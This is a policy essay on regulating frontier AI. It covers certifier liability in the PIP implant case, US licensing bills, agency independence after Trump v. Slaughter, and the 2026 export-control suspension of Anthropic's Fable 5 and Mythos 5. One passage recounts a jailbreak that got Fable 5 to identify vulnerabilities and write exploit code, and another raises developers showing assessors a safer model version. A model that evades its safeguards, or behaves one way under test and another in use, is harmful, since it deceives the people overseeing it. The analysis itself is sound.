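Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. The case is the best-known European test of what compensation people can get when a checker misses a danger that harms them.

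EU law required a private certifier, called a notified body, to approve PIP's quality system before PIP could sell the implants. PIP chose and paid the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the visits. TÜV did not examine the company's business records or test any implants. French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010.

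Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman, received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed. PIP was insolvent by then, so she sued the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017). She claimed €40,000 for non-financial harm, according to Irish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*. Germany's highest civil court asked the Court of Justice what duties EU law had imposed on TÜV and whom they protected.

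In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, the Court held that a notified body's role is to protect the final recipients of the devices (Palmer and Campbell, 2017). But the notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or read business records. It had to act only when it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The Court left it to national law to decide whether a notified body that failed in these duties owed patients compensation.

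The answer has varied by country. In June 2017 the German court rejected Schmitt's claim because she had not shown that TÜV had any reason to suspect PIP. In 2020, too late to help Schmitt, the same court accepted in another implant case that patients could in principle sue a notified body, because the law governing such bodies existed partly to protect patients.

In France, by contrast, a commercial court in Toulon ordered TÜV in January 2017 to make provisional payments of €3,000 each to about 20,000 women, €60 million in total. In May 2021, in another case, a Paris appeal court upheld a finding that TÜV had been negligent. The French litigation depended partly on PIP's purchasing records, because a certifier that read them could have noticed that the company was buying far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold. Women with the same implants, certified by the same firm,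 could therefore get some money in France, after waiting years, but nothing in Germany.

The case is directly relevant to the EU's AI Act, which relies on notified bodies to check AI in many medical devices. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* also examines what the case means for private certification in general. Under *Schmitt*, a certifier's liability depends heavily on what the law requires it to check, so legislators who give an AI verifier narrow duties also protect it from lawsuits. Because the FRONTIER Act shields verifiers from claims for ordinary negligence, the families of people who died after a careless assessment would be worse off than PIP's victims in France. That would matter most if the developer, like PIP, could not pay.

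The EU adopted a stricter medical device regulation in 2017. Notified bodies must now visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and test samples. An AI law could similarly let a verifier test the version of a model that the public is using without warning the developer. This would expose a developer that had supplied a safer version for the official assessment, much as PIP showed its inspectors the approved gel.

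Proving negligence would be harder with AI than with implants. A chemist can tell medical gel from industrial silicone, and PIP's approved design required the medical gel. A family suing an AI verifier over a virus test would first have to convince a court of what a competent test looks like, and experts who design such tests don't yet agree on that.

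## Bills for a federal agency that must approve frontier models

In May 2023 OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license development of the most capable AI and could revoke licences. That September the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a short framework for a law. Under it, developers of models such as GPT-4 would need a licence from an independent oversight body, which could audit applicants and would apply strict conflict-of-interest rules to its staff.

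A licensing agency is a public body whose permission is required to begin or continue an activity. Two later Senate bills come close to creating one, but neither makes developers wait for approval. The first lets a company release its model unless officials object, and the second requires officials to test the model but gives them no power to reject it.

### S. 5616 and the power to say no

Senator Mitt Romney, a Republican, and four other senators, including Republicans, Democrats and an independent, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) on December 19, 2024. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later, but it sets out a review procedure in more detail than most later proposals.

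The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or designed for work in biology, chemistry, nuclear science or cybersecurity. The models also had to be "accessible to users in the United States". This is an odd condition for a review that is supposed to happen before release, because a developer could have argued that its unreleased model was not yet accessible to anyone.

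For the company in the virus example, the procedure would have run like this:

1. The office designs a test. It also sets a baseline, which measures how well a person could make the virus without access to a frontier model.
2. The company runs the test on its own model and sends in the results, with written notice that it wants to release the model.
3. The head of the office, an under secretary of commerce, may start a review. Officials score the company's results with a standard rubric and can ask for more material. They have 90 days from accepting the notice.
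4. If the review finds that the model poses "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security, the under secretary may prohibit its release. The company must hear of this within five days of the end of the review, with an explanation.
5. The company can ask for a second review, which also has to finish within 90 days, or appeal to the secretary of commerce, who has another 90 days to decide.

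A person who knowingly released a prohibited model could have gone to prison for up to ten years. Other violations could have led to fines of up to $1 million a day.

The best idea in S. 5616 is its baseline, which compares every model with a world that has no frontier models. A company therefore couldn't excuse a dangerous release by pointing to a dangerous competitor. The FRONTIER Act leaves the choice of baseline to its verifiers. S. 5616 still doesn't define how much extra danger is too much. It leaves that to the rubric, but at least a public official would write it.

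The bill was much weaker on timing, because no clause stopped a company from releasing its model during the review. The bill allowed the secretary of commerce to close this gap with regulations on timing but did not require it. Without those regulations, a company could have released its model the day after sending its notice and received a prohibition three months later. It could then have switched off an online service, but if it had published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, people all over the world would already have had copies.

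The review was also optional. If the under secretary did nothing, the company could go ahead, and there would be no decision to question.

A developer that lost its appeal against a prohibition could probably have gone to court. The bill doesn't mention judicial review, but courts normally presume that Congress meant to allow it. The public would have learned little about the office's decisions. The office would have had to protect companies' sensitive information, and its yearly report to Congress needed to include only the number of reviews and their outcomes. Congress would also have received the rubric, but the bill didn't require the office to publish it.

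S. 5616 was meant to address the shortage of expertise. The office could have hired up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules on pay, and eight other agencies would each have had to lend it at least one employee. Thomas defends a FINRA-style regulator partly on the ground that Congress never gives public agencies this kind of freedom over pay. Five senators were evidently willing to grant it, although the $50 million their bill would have authorised was small compared with the salaries and computing budgets of AI companies.

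### The Risk Evaluation Act and the duty to be tested

U.S. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, on September 29, 2025. The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days after enactment to set up a testing programme for every system trained with more than 10^26 operations.

The department's own staff would do much of the testing. On request, a developer would have to hand over its code, training data and model weights, and the testers would attack the model at least as skillfully as the department expects real attackers to. This is a big improvement on S. 5616, which would have let the company run the test and report its own score.

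The programme would also cover a wider range of harms than S. 5616, which barred its office from requiring tests for anything except chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The Risk Evaluation Act adds loss of control, deception of a system's operators, and significant erosion of civil liberties, competition and "healthy labor markets". It's hard to see how anyone could test an unreleased model for its effect on the labour market.

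The bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* bars a developer from releasing a covered system unless it takes part in the programme and supplies what the department asks for. The developer then receives a formal report on the risks. It could release the model immediately afterwards, even if the report found that the model could guide a beginner through making a virus. The article describes this arrangement as "pre-market approvals", but the bill requires no approval and sets no passing score.

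Officials might still gain a veto in practice. The bill sets no deadline for finishing a test and doesn't define what counts as taking part, so the department could hold up a release by asking for more data. A company that refused would risk a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls the result a "de facto regulatory scheme", even though the bill gives the department no formal power to regulate developers.

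An informal veto is worse for accountability than a formal one. An official who refuses a licence must sign a decision and give reasons, which a court can examine. If the official instead keeps asking questions, there may never be a decision, and the bill provides no appeal. A deadline and a written finding would help both the developer and the public.

Secrecy is the bill's other main weakness. The standardised testing would be classified, and so would any outside assessments. Blumenthal said the bill would give the public information about the models, according to Biometric Update, but no clause requires the department to publish any results. Developers would get their own reports, and Congress would get a yearly plan that analyses the findings.

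The plan matters because the sponsors designed the programme partly as an experiment. Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements. It would also have to develop options, up to and including nationalisation, for the possible arrival of superintelligence. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. It makes sense to find out whether the tests work before giving anyone the power to ban a model based on their results. But Chemical Facility Security News points out that the bill provides no new money for the experiment.

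Testing before release also misses dangers that appear only in use. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor quoted by Biometric Update, wants lawmakers to combine testing with a system for reporting harmful incidents, which the Risk Evaluation Act lacks. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no action on the bill since the day it was introduced, when the Senate referred it to committee. The bill will lapse in early January 2027.

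### Permission or intervention in the 2026 proposals

The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 gave Congress a new reason to act. Most of the proposals that followed would let the government intervene rather than require developers to get its approval. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports on a July bill that would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models.

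Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, favours mandatory government review of the most advanced models and thinks third-party audits alone are not enough, according to the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, which cites a September report in the Washington Examiner. This second-hand account omits the most important detail, which is whether a company could release its model before the review ended.

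On November 19 Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of their SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and a "targeted emergency authority" to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. States could adopt stronger rules. Maloy, a Utah Republican, said that companies should show they have "done their homework" before their systems are widely used, and that the bill would have outsiders check the work. The sponsors are still taking advice on the text.

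| Proposal | Does a developer need approval before release? | What could the government do? |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 framework | Yes, in the form of a licence | Refuse the licence |
| S. 5616 (2024) | No, but it must submit test results | Prohibit release after a review |
| Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | No, but it must take part in testing | Fine a developer that doesn't take part |
| Gottheimer's review (2026) | Unclear | Unclear |
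| FRONTIER Act (2026) | No | Halt a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| SAFE AI Act outline (2026) | The sponsors' announcement mentions no approval | Impose penalties, or stop a model in an emergency |

Anthropic's draft bill would also allow only intervention, and a judge would have to agree to it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

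The choice between permission and intervention matters most when nobody is sure how dangerous a model is. Suppose the virus test gives an ambiguous result. If the company needs permission, it cannot sell the model until it shows that the model is safe enough. If the government can only intervene, the company can sell the model until officials show that it is too dangerous. Tests of frontier models often give ambiguous results, so this choice would decide many cases.

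Requiring approval also affects what the public can find out, because the agency must make a decision on each release and somebody must sign it. An agency that can only intervene leaves a record when it stops a model, but possibly none when it lets a dangerous one through.

### What an agency keeps, and how it weakens

A federal agency is subject by default to notice-and-comment rulemaking, the Freedom of Information Act, judicial review and congressional oversight. Congress would have to write equivalent safeguards into the law for a private verifier. Criminal law also bars the agency's employees from working on matters in which they have a financial interest. S. 5616 did not need to mention any of these safeguards, but several of them would protect the public less well in AI licensing than in other areas.

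National security weakens notice and comment, FOIA and judicial review at once. FOIA exempts properly classified records. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts military and foreign affairs functions from notice and comment, and an office created to keep weapons knowledge from terrorists might claim that exemption for its rubric. A developer would have trouble contesting a refusal based on evidence it could not see. A similar problem arose in *Ralls v. CFIUS*, after President Obama ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farm projects near a navy site in Oregon. In 2014 a federal appeals court held that the company was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence, but not the classified evidence.

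The questions in a virus test have to stay secret, but an agency can publish the acceptable level of risk and report whether each model met it.

An agency's judgement also depends on its evidence, which under S. 5616 would have come from the company. Officials could have asked for more material, but they had no express right to run the tests themselves. If a company missed a dangerous ability because it didn't try hard enough to find it, the agency would be reviewing results that showed no sign of it. Random repeat tests like those in Gujarat would be an inexpensive precaution.

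AI companies could also capture the agency. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, notes that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. The agency would have to recruit from the companies it regulates and would lose many of its staff back to them. Hatheway was writing about a White House plan for industry executives and officials to jointly design a review of new models. She argued that such a group would lack independence and that reviewing a model "without consequence" is not meaningful oversight.

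Blumenthal and Hawley asked for strict conflict-of-interest rules in 2023, but their 2025 bill contains none beyond the ordinary ones for federal employees. A stricter rule could, for example, bar testers from taking a job with a developer for two years after examining its model.

### What "independent" means after *Slaughter*

Both Senate bills would put one official in charge, and the president could dismiss that official at any time. The 2023 framework proposed an independent body instead, and Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has called for an independent commission.

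In American law, an "independent" agency used to mean one whose board members the president could not dismiss at will. The Supreme Court accepted this arrangement for the FTC in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), reasoning that the commission's work was mainly legislative and judicial rather than executive. Courts at first applied that ruling broadly to other multi-member boards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

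In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court overruled that precedent, leaving an exception only for agencies that exercise no executive power. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the constitution's text, history and structure settle the matter. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor accused the majority of turning the president's duty to carry out the laws into a licence to defy them, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

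The Federal Reserve has kept its independence for now. The Court voted five to four to let Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, stay in office while her case continues. But an AI licensing commission would be far more like the FTC than a central bank.

Congress can still create a commission and call it independent. Its members could vote in public and publish dissents, whereas a single under secretary would decide alone. But the president could dismiss a member the day after a vote. A law could discourage this by requiring the president to give Congress written reasons for a dismissal, and by requiring the commission to publish any message from the White House about a particular model.

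A bill might make better use of the exception left by *Slaughter* if it separated testing from permission. One body would run the virus test and publish the result, with no power to license, fine or demand documents. An official whom the president can dismiss would then decide whether to allow the release. The testing body would have a decent chance of qualifying for the exception, although the Court has not said how far it extends. The president could still get a favoured company's model approved, but only by openly disregarding a published test result.

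That publicity would matter because members of the public usually lack standing to challenge an approval that is too lenient. A rival developer would have a better chance, because courts often accept lost sales as an injury. Competitors might therefore be best able to challenge a lax approval, though their interest in public safety is incidental.

### The comparison with drugs

Supporters of licensing often point to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Hatheway makes the comparison because drug companies have to run clinical trials under the FDA's rules, while AI companies test their products in private.

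Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the idea in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They call the FDA's method approval regulation, meaning that the government requires a minimum of experiments and grants a licence that depends on the results. They find that it would fit frontier AI badly if legislators simply copied it, for four reasons:

- It is hard to define the product. A pill stays the same after approval, but a developer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools every few weeks.
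- Nobody knows enough about the possible harms to attach probabilities to them, so a regulator may not know what to test for.
- The harm can spread. A bad drug mostly injures those who take it, while a model that helps one person make a virus endangers people who have never used AI.
- Several companies may share responsibility for a single system. One trains the model, another adapts it and a third sells the finished service.

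The third reason makes testing harder but also strengthens the case for requiring permission, because victims of an outbreak can't choose whether to accept the risk, as patients can when they discuss a drug with their doctor. The first two are more serious objections, because a licence means little if the test behind it is unreliable. Carpenter and Ezell think better tests, and experience with other kinds of AI regulation, could solve some of these problems, which supports the Risk Evaluation Act's plan to learn from testing first.

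The comparison also shows that self-testing need not matter much if there are other protections. Drug companies pay for and run their own trials, much as developers would have run their own evaluations under S. 5616. But the FDA can inspect trial sites and must approve a new drug before it goes on sale, while S. 5616 included neither protection.

FDA approval is also hard for outsiders to contest. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a group of doctors' challenge to the agency's looser rules for the abortion drug mifepristone, because the rules had not injured the doctors themselves.

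### The comparison with nuclear power

Nuclear licensing gives outsiders a better chance to be heard. Federal law lets anyone whose interests a reactor licence may affect request a hearing, and people who live nearby usually qualify. They can then question the evidence before the reactor starts up. Neither Senate bill gives outsiders a similar right.

A hearing right for people who live near a hazard would need some adapting, because an engineered virus could spread anywhere and anyone could claim the right. Congress could instead fund a public advocate with a security clearance to see the classified results and argue against a release on the public's behalf.

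The history of nuclear regulation also suggests that the agency approving AI models should not be one that promotes AI. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors. Critics thought it went easy on the industry, and in 1974 Congress split it in two. A new regulator took over licensing, and much of the rest later became part of the Energy Department, where Hawley and Blumenthal want to put AI testing. The department has powerful computers and long experience with secret weapons research, so it is a practical choice for running the tests. It would be a worse choice for deciding which models can be released if it also had the job of promoting AI. The same concern applies to the Commerce Department, which exists largely to help American business.

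Opponents of licensing draw another lesson from nuclear power. American companies have completed very few reactors since the 1980s, and critics blame the regulator for much of the delay and cost. Cheap gas and badly managed construction also contributed, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline licensing caused. But a regulator that is blamed for accidents and gets no credit for useful products has a reason to be slow, and so would an AI agency.

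### Whether licensing protects the largest companies

Altman's request in 2023 led to suspicion that big developers want a licence because they can afford one and their future rivals can't. By 2025 he had changed his position and told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. OpenAI does now support the FRONTIER Act, which doesn't require approval.

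Amuse on X argues against licensing from the right. A company with $5 billion in revenue can afford a compliance department and wait for a slow review, while a laboratory with 12 engineers may run out of money first. If the government halts the laboratory's model, investors leave and engineers take other jobs, so winning an appeal months later does little good. The newsletter cites a Cato Institute study that describes audits and impact assessments as natural places for regulatory capture. It also reports that Vice President JD Vance said in September that he was uneasy that frontier companies were themselves asking for the rules.

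The usual reply is that thresholds exempt small firms. Training a model with more than 10^26 operations costs at least tens of millions of dollars, so a company that does it isn't small. Amuse on X concedes much of this for the FRONTIER Act, which requires only the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier, but still objects that a few approved verifiers could become a bottleneck.

The reply is weaker for the Senate bills, because neither has a revenue test and both define a developer broadly. S. 5616 includes anyone who "fine-tunes" a covered model, meaning trains it further, and S. 2938 includes anyone who "substantially modifies" one. A start-up with 12 engineers that adapted a large, freely available model for hospitals could have had to run the government's evaluation under S. 5616, or to join the Energy Department's programme under S. 2938. If it released its product without joining,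 it would owe at least $1 million a day.

A blanket exemption for small firms would be dangerous, because a few hours of further training can remove a model's safeguards against helping with weapons. A better rule would require a new review only when a modification could affect the dangerous abilities the agency tests for, and the agency would pay for small firms' tests.

The thresholds will also go out of date. As computing gets cheaper, more small companies will reach 10^26 operations. As training methods improve, some dangerous models will need less computing power and escape review. Under both bills, changing the definition would require Congress to act. Under S. 5616, the commerce secretary could only recommend changes. Under the other bill, a new definition from the energy secretary would take effect only after Congress enacted a resolution approving it. This keeps an important decision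 with elected legislators, but they would have to revisit it every year or two, and Congress has not yet passed either bill.

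## The 2026 export-control action against Anthropic's models

For eighteen days in June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed something close to a licence requirement for releasing frontier models, although Congress has never enacted one. The department's order led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after releasing them, and Anthropic needed the government's agreement to switch them back on. The department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which is mainly meant to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign rivals. The Act removes most of the safeguards that normally apply to federal agencies.

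### June 2: a voluntary procedure

President Trump postponed an executive order on advanced AI in May, saying he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. The administration had reportedly considered mandatory reviews of new models but dropped the idea, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). An earlier version of the order allowed 90 days for a review, according to a law firm writing on Mondaq (2026), but the version Trump signed on June 2 allows 30 days.

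The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave federal agencies 60 days to design the following procedure:

1. The agencies develop a classified test of what AI models can do in cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
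4. The developer and the government may choose those partners together.

The order states that this procedure does not authorise a mandatory licence and that nobody can enforce any part of the order against the government in court. It covers only cyber capabilities, so the model in the virus example could go on sale without even a voluntary review.

### June 9 to 12: release and withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying system, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. The agencies had not yet designed the new procedure, but a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release (Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*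 (2026)).

Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. It made Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic has confirmed this much. Other details come from unnamed sources in several outlets, which Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s*, brings together:

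- Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to senior officials on June 11. One source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.
- Officials suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Anthropic said the White House never raised this with it.
- White House officials said they spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate and used export controls as a last resort. A source familiar with Anthropic said it had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and no earlier warning of a national security threat.

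David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, publicly gave the government's account, saying that officials had asked Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Amodei reportedly argued in several phone calls that the jailbreak was narrow. Anthropic therefore had some chance to make its case, but nothing like a formal hearing.

The order arrived at 5:21 that Friday afternoon. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the concern, and the government had offered only verbal evidence of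 a jailbreak.

The public learned the letter's contents from the press. Reuters saw a copy on June 15, and Bloomberg published it the next day. In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models.

### June 26 to July 1: return on unpublished terms

On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 without a licence. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes him as writing that appropriate safeguards were in place. Four days later the department lifted the controls on both models. Lutnick posted that it had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced* (Gold, 2026). Only four weeks earlier, the executive order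 had disclaimed any power to require approval.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The post adds that the Commerce Department's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the office thought that about the old safeguards, it is unclear why the Commerce Department had banned the model. But this is Anthropic's summary of the office's view, and the office's analysis isn't public.

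Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for government testing. Anthropic doesn't call these promises conditions of the models' return, so the public doesn't know what the government demanded. The computing power makes the government's testers slightly dependent on the company they test, as OpenAI's free credits did with METR.

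OpenAI went through a less formal version of the same process. At the White House's request, it limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI said it did not "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". Eastland and Cook report that the company also made "significant changes" at the government's request before releasing the model, called Sol, but they do not describe the changes or say how they learned of them.

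| Step | Legal power | Published finding | Was the company heard? | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June 2 | The president's general authority | None about any model | Anthropic says it worked with officials on the approach | None known |
| Export controls, June 12 | Export Control Reform Act | None | In phone calls, by most accounts | A customer's lawsuit, and questions from Congress |
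| Return of the models, June 26–30 | The same Act | A post announcing approval, without an analysis | Yes, in private talks | Questions from Congress |
| GPT-5.6 limits and changes | None made public | None | In private talks | Questions from Congress |

### What the export-control law takes away

The most important exemption, section 4821 of title 50 of the US Code, frees government actions under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on notice and comment, formal hearings and judicial review. The Commerce Department could therefore send its letter without inviting comments, and Anthropic could not bring the usual lawsuit claiming the decision was arbitrary or badly reasoned.

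Section 4819 requires a formal hearing before a civil penalty, so Anthropic would have been entitled to one if it had disobeyed and the department had tried to fine it. But a company that disobeys to get that hearing also risks criminal charges.

FOIA still applies, but section 4820 requires the department to withhold licence applications, licensing decisions and related information unless the secretary finds that releasing them is in the national interest. Most of the file on Fable 5 probably falls under that rule. However, the department must provide the information if the chair or senior minority member of a congressional committee responsible for export controls asks for it. The committee must normally keep it confidential.

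The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has regularly sent such letters to block sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, and often follows them with public rules. The Anthropic letter was much broader because it applied to nearly every foreigner in the world.

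### Whether using a model is an export

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act allowed the order. A user in Paris who sends Fable 5 a question never receives the model, which stays on a server. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department's rules treat cloud computing as a service outside export controls, and that merely being able to access a technology does not count as receiving it. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in a few named countries without explaining how that rule could cover all foreigners.

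The government has two plausible replies. Foreign laboratories can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of its answers, a practice called distillation, so access to the model may gradually transfer the technology. An answer that explains how to break into a computer system may also be controlled technology itself. Rozenshtein (2026) takes this second argument seriously in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* and calls the legal framework "facially plausible". But the order restricted the models rather than particular answers, and the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not clearly cover it.

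The law is also poorly suited to the danger, because it controls what foreigners receive. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, American hackers could have kept using Fable 5.

### Which claims a court could still hear

The exemption from ordinary judicial review leaves two kinds of claim. One is that the department plainly exceeded its powers, which is hard to prove. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese clothing manufacturer argued that the department had no power under the same Act to restrict it over forced labour. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the restriction because the company had not shown a clear violation of the Act.

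Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic's, asked a federal court in Washington on June 23 to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under two statutes (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026)). The department lifted the controls a week later and can now argue that there is nothing left for a judge to decide, so a government may be able to avoid defending an order in court by withdrawing it quickly.

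Constitutional claims also survive. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee bring such claims because Congress had not clearly ruled them out, and section 4821 doesn't mention them. A developer in Anthropic's position could make at least two:

- It could argue that the government took away valuable property without due process. *Ralls*, the wind farm case, would help it claim a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence. A court might accept a hearing after the event in an emergency, but the government would have to offer one at some point.
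- It could argue that the order violated the First Amendment, either by restricting access to information or by punishing the company for its opinions. Anthropic had already sued the Pentagon for retaliation in a separate dispute over military uses of its models (Michigan Public (2026)).

The evidence for retaliation in the export case is mixed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. But Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute, and a government that wanted to punish Anthropic would probably not have settled in eighteen days.

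### What Congress asked

On June 18 two Democrats and two Republicans sent Lutnick a letter with 12 questions (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether Anthropic had seen it, and what would persuade him to lift the controls. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process for identifying an "emerging technology". A failure to follow it may be the best legal argument against the order, because the Export Control Reform Act itself sets out that process, so the exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't remove it.

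Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, answered part of that question at a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing in July. He said there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government had based the decision on its own assessment of the risks, not on a phone call, but he declined to confirm whether Jassy had raised concerns. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

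In August, five Democratic senators were still asking who decides, under what law and by what standard (U.S. Senate, 2026). They also asked whether officials had used the threat of export controls to obtain changes to a model, and how officials record requests for such changes.

### Speed, secrecy and the size of the problem

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless (2026) describes the government's case for stopping the export first and settling the technical argument later. If a jailbreak did give foreign hackers a powerful weapon, they could use it during a month of public comments. Publishing the technique would also help them, and some of the evidence might come from spies.

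These are good reasons to act before a hearing and to keep some evidence secret. They don't explain why the department published no general account of the danger once Anthropic had fixed the problem, or why its order had no expiry date.

Both companies objected that the measures were excessive for the problems officials had found. Anthropic reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. If so, banning Fable 5 removed very little danger. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic.

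Officials may have worried less about what the jailbreak had produced so far than about what a better one might release from the same system. An unnamed official told Axios that other models had not reached Mythos's level. Anthropic replies that nobody had found a jailbreak that broadly unlocked Mythos-level abilities, and that no developer can promise perfect resistance to jailbreaks. An independent technical review could have tested both positions. Without one, outsiders have a detailed analysis from Anthropic, which has a great deal of money at stake, and almost nothing from the government.

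### Would a statute protect people better?

Under the voluntary order, developers can refuse a review without breaking any rule, which a licensing law would not allow. That freedom has meant much less since June. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's procedure. Cooperating may not protect them either. If Reuters' source is right, Anthropic had the government's approval for Fable 5 and lost it within three days.

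The order gives the public even less. The test is classified and voluntary for developers, nobody has to publish the results, and the president can revoke the arrangement at any time. Several critics of the June action, including Anthropic, want Congress to replace it. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. The senators' letter lists much of what such a process needs: notice, a chance to submit technical evidence, deadlines, a standard for emergencies and a right of appeal.

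But passing a statute does not guarantee these protections. Congress chose to leave them out of the Export Control Reform Act, which is itself a statute. A new law could also leave the government free to use export controls instead. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, but Lutnick's letter cited foreign military intelligence. Unless Congress also limits the use of export controls against models already on sale to the public, a future secretary could send a similar letter for the same reason.

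## Courts, liability shields and insurance

A person harmed by an AI system can sue the developer without waiting for an official or a verifier to act. Families of people who died after long conversations with chatbots have been suing since 2024 under existing tort law, so they didn't need a new AI law.

### How a lawsuit oversees a developer

Suppose somebody uses the model in the virus example to start an outbreak, and a victim's family sues the company.

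1. The family says what the company did wrong. For negligence, it must show that the company owed the victim a duty of care and took less care than a reasonable developer would. For product liability, it must show that the model was defective, for example because a safer design was practical or the warnings were inadequate.
2. The family proves causation, meaning that the outbreak would not have happened without the model's help and was a foreseeable result of the company's failure. The company will reply that a criminal caused it, or that the same instructions were in a library.
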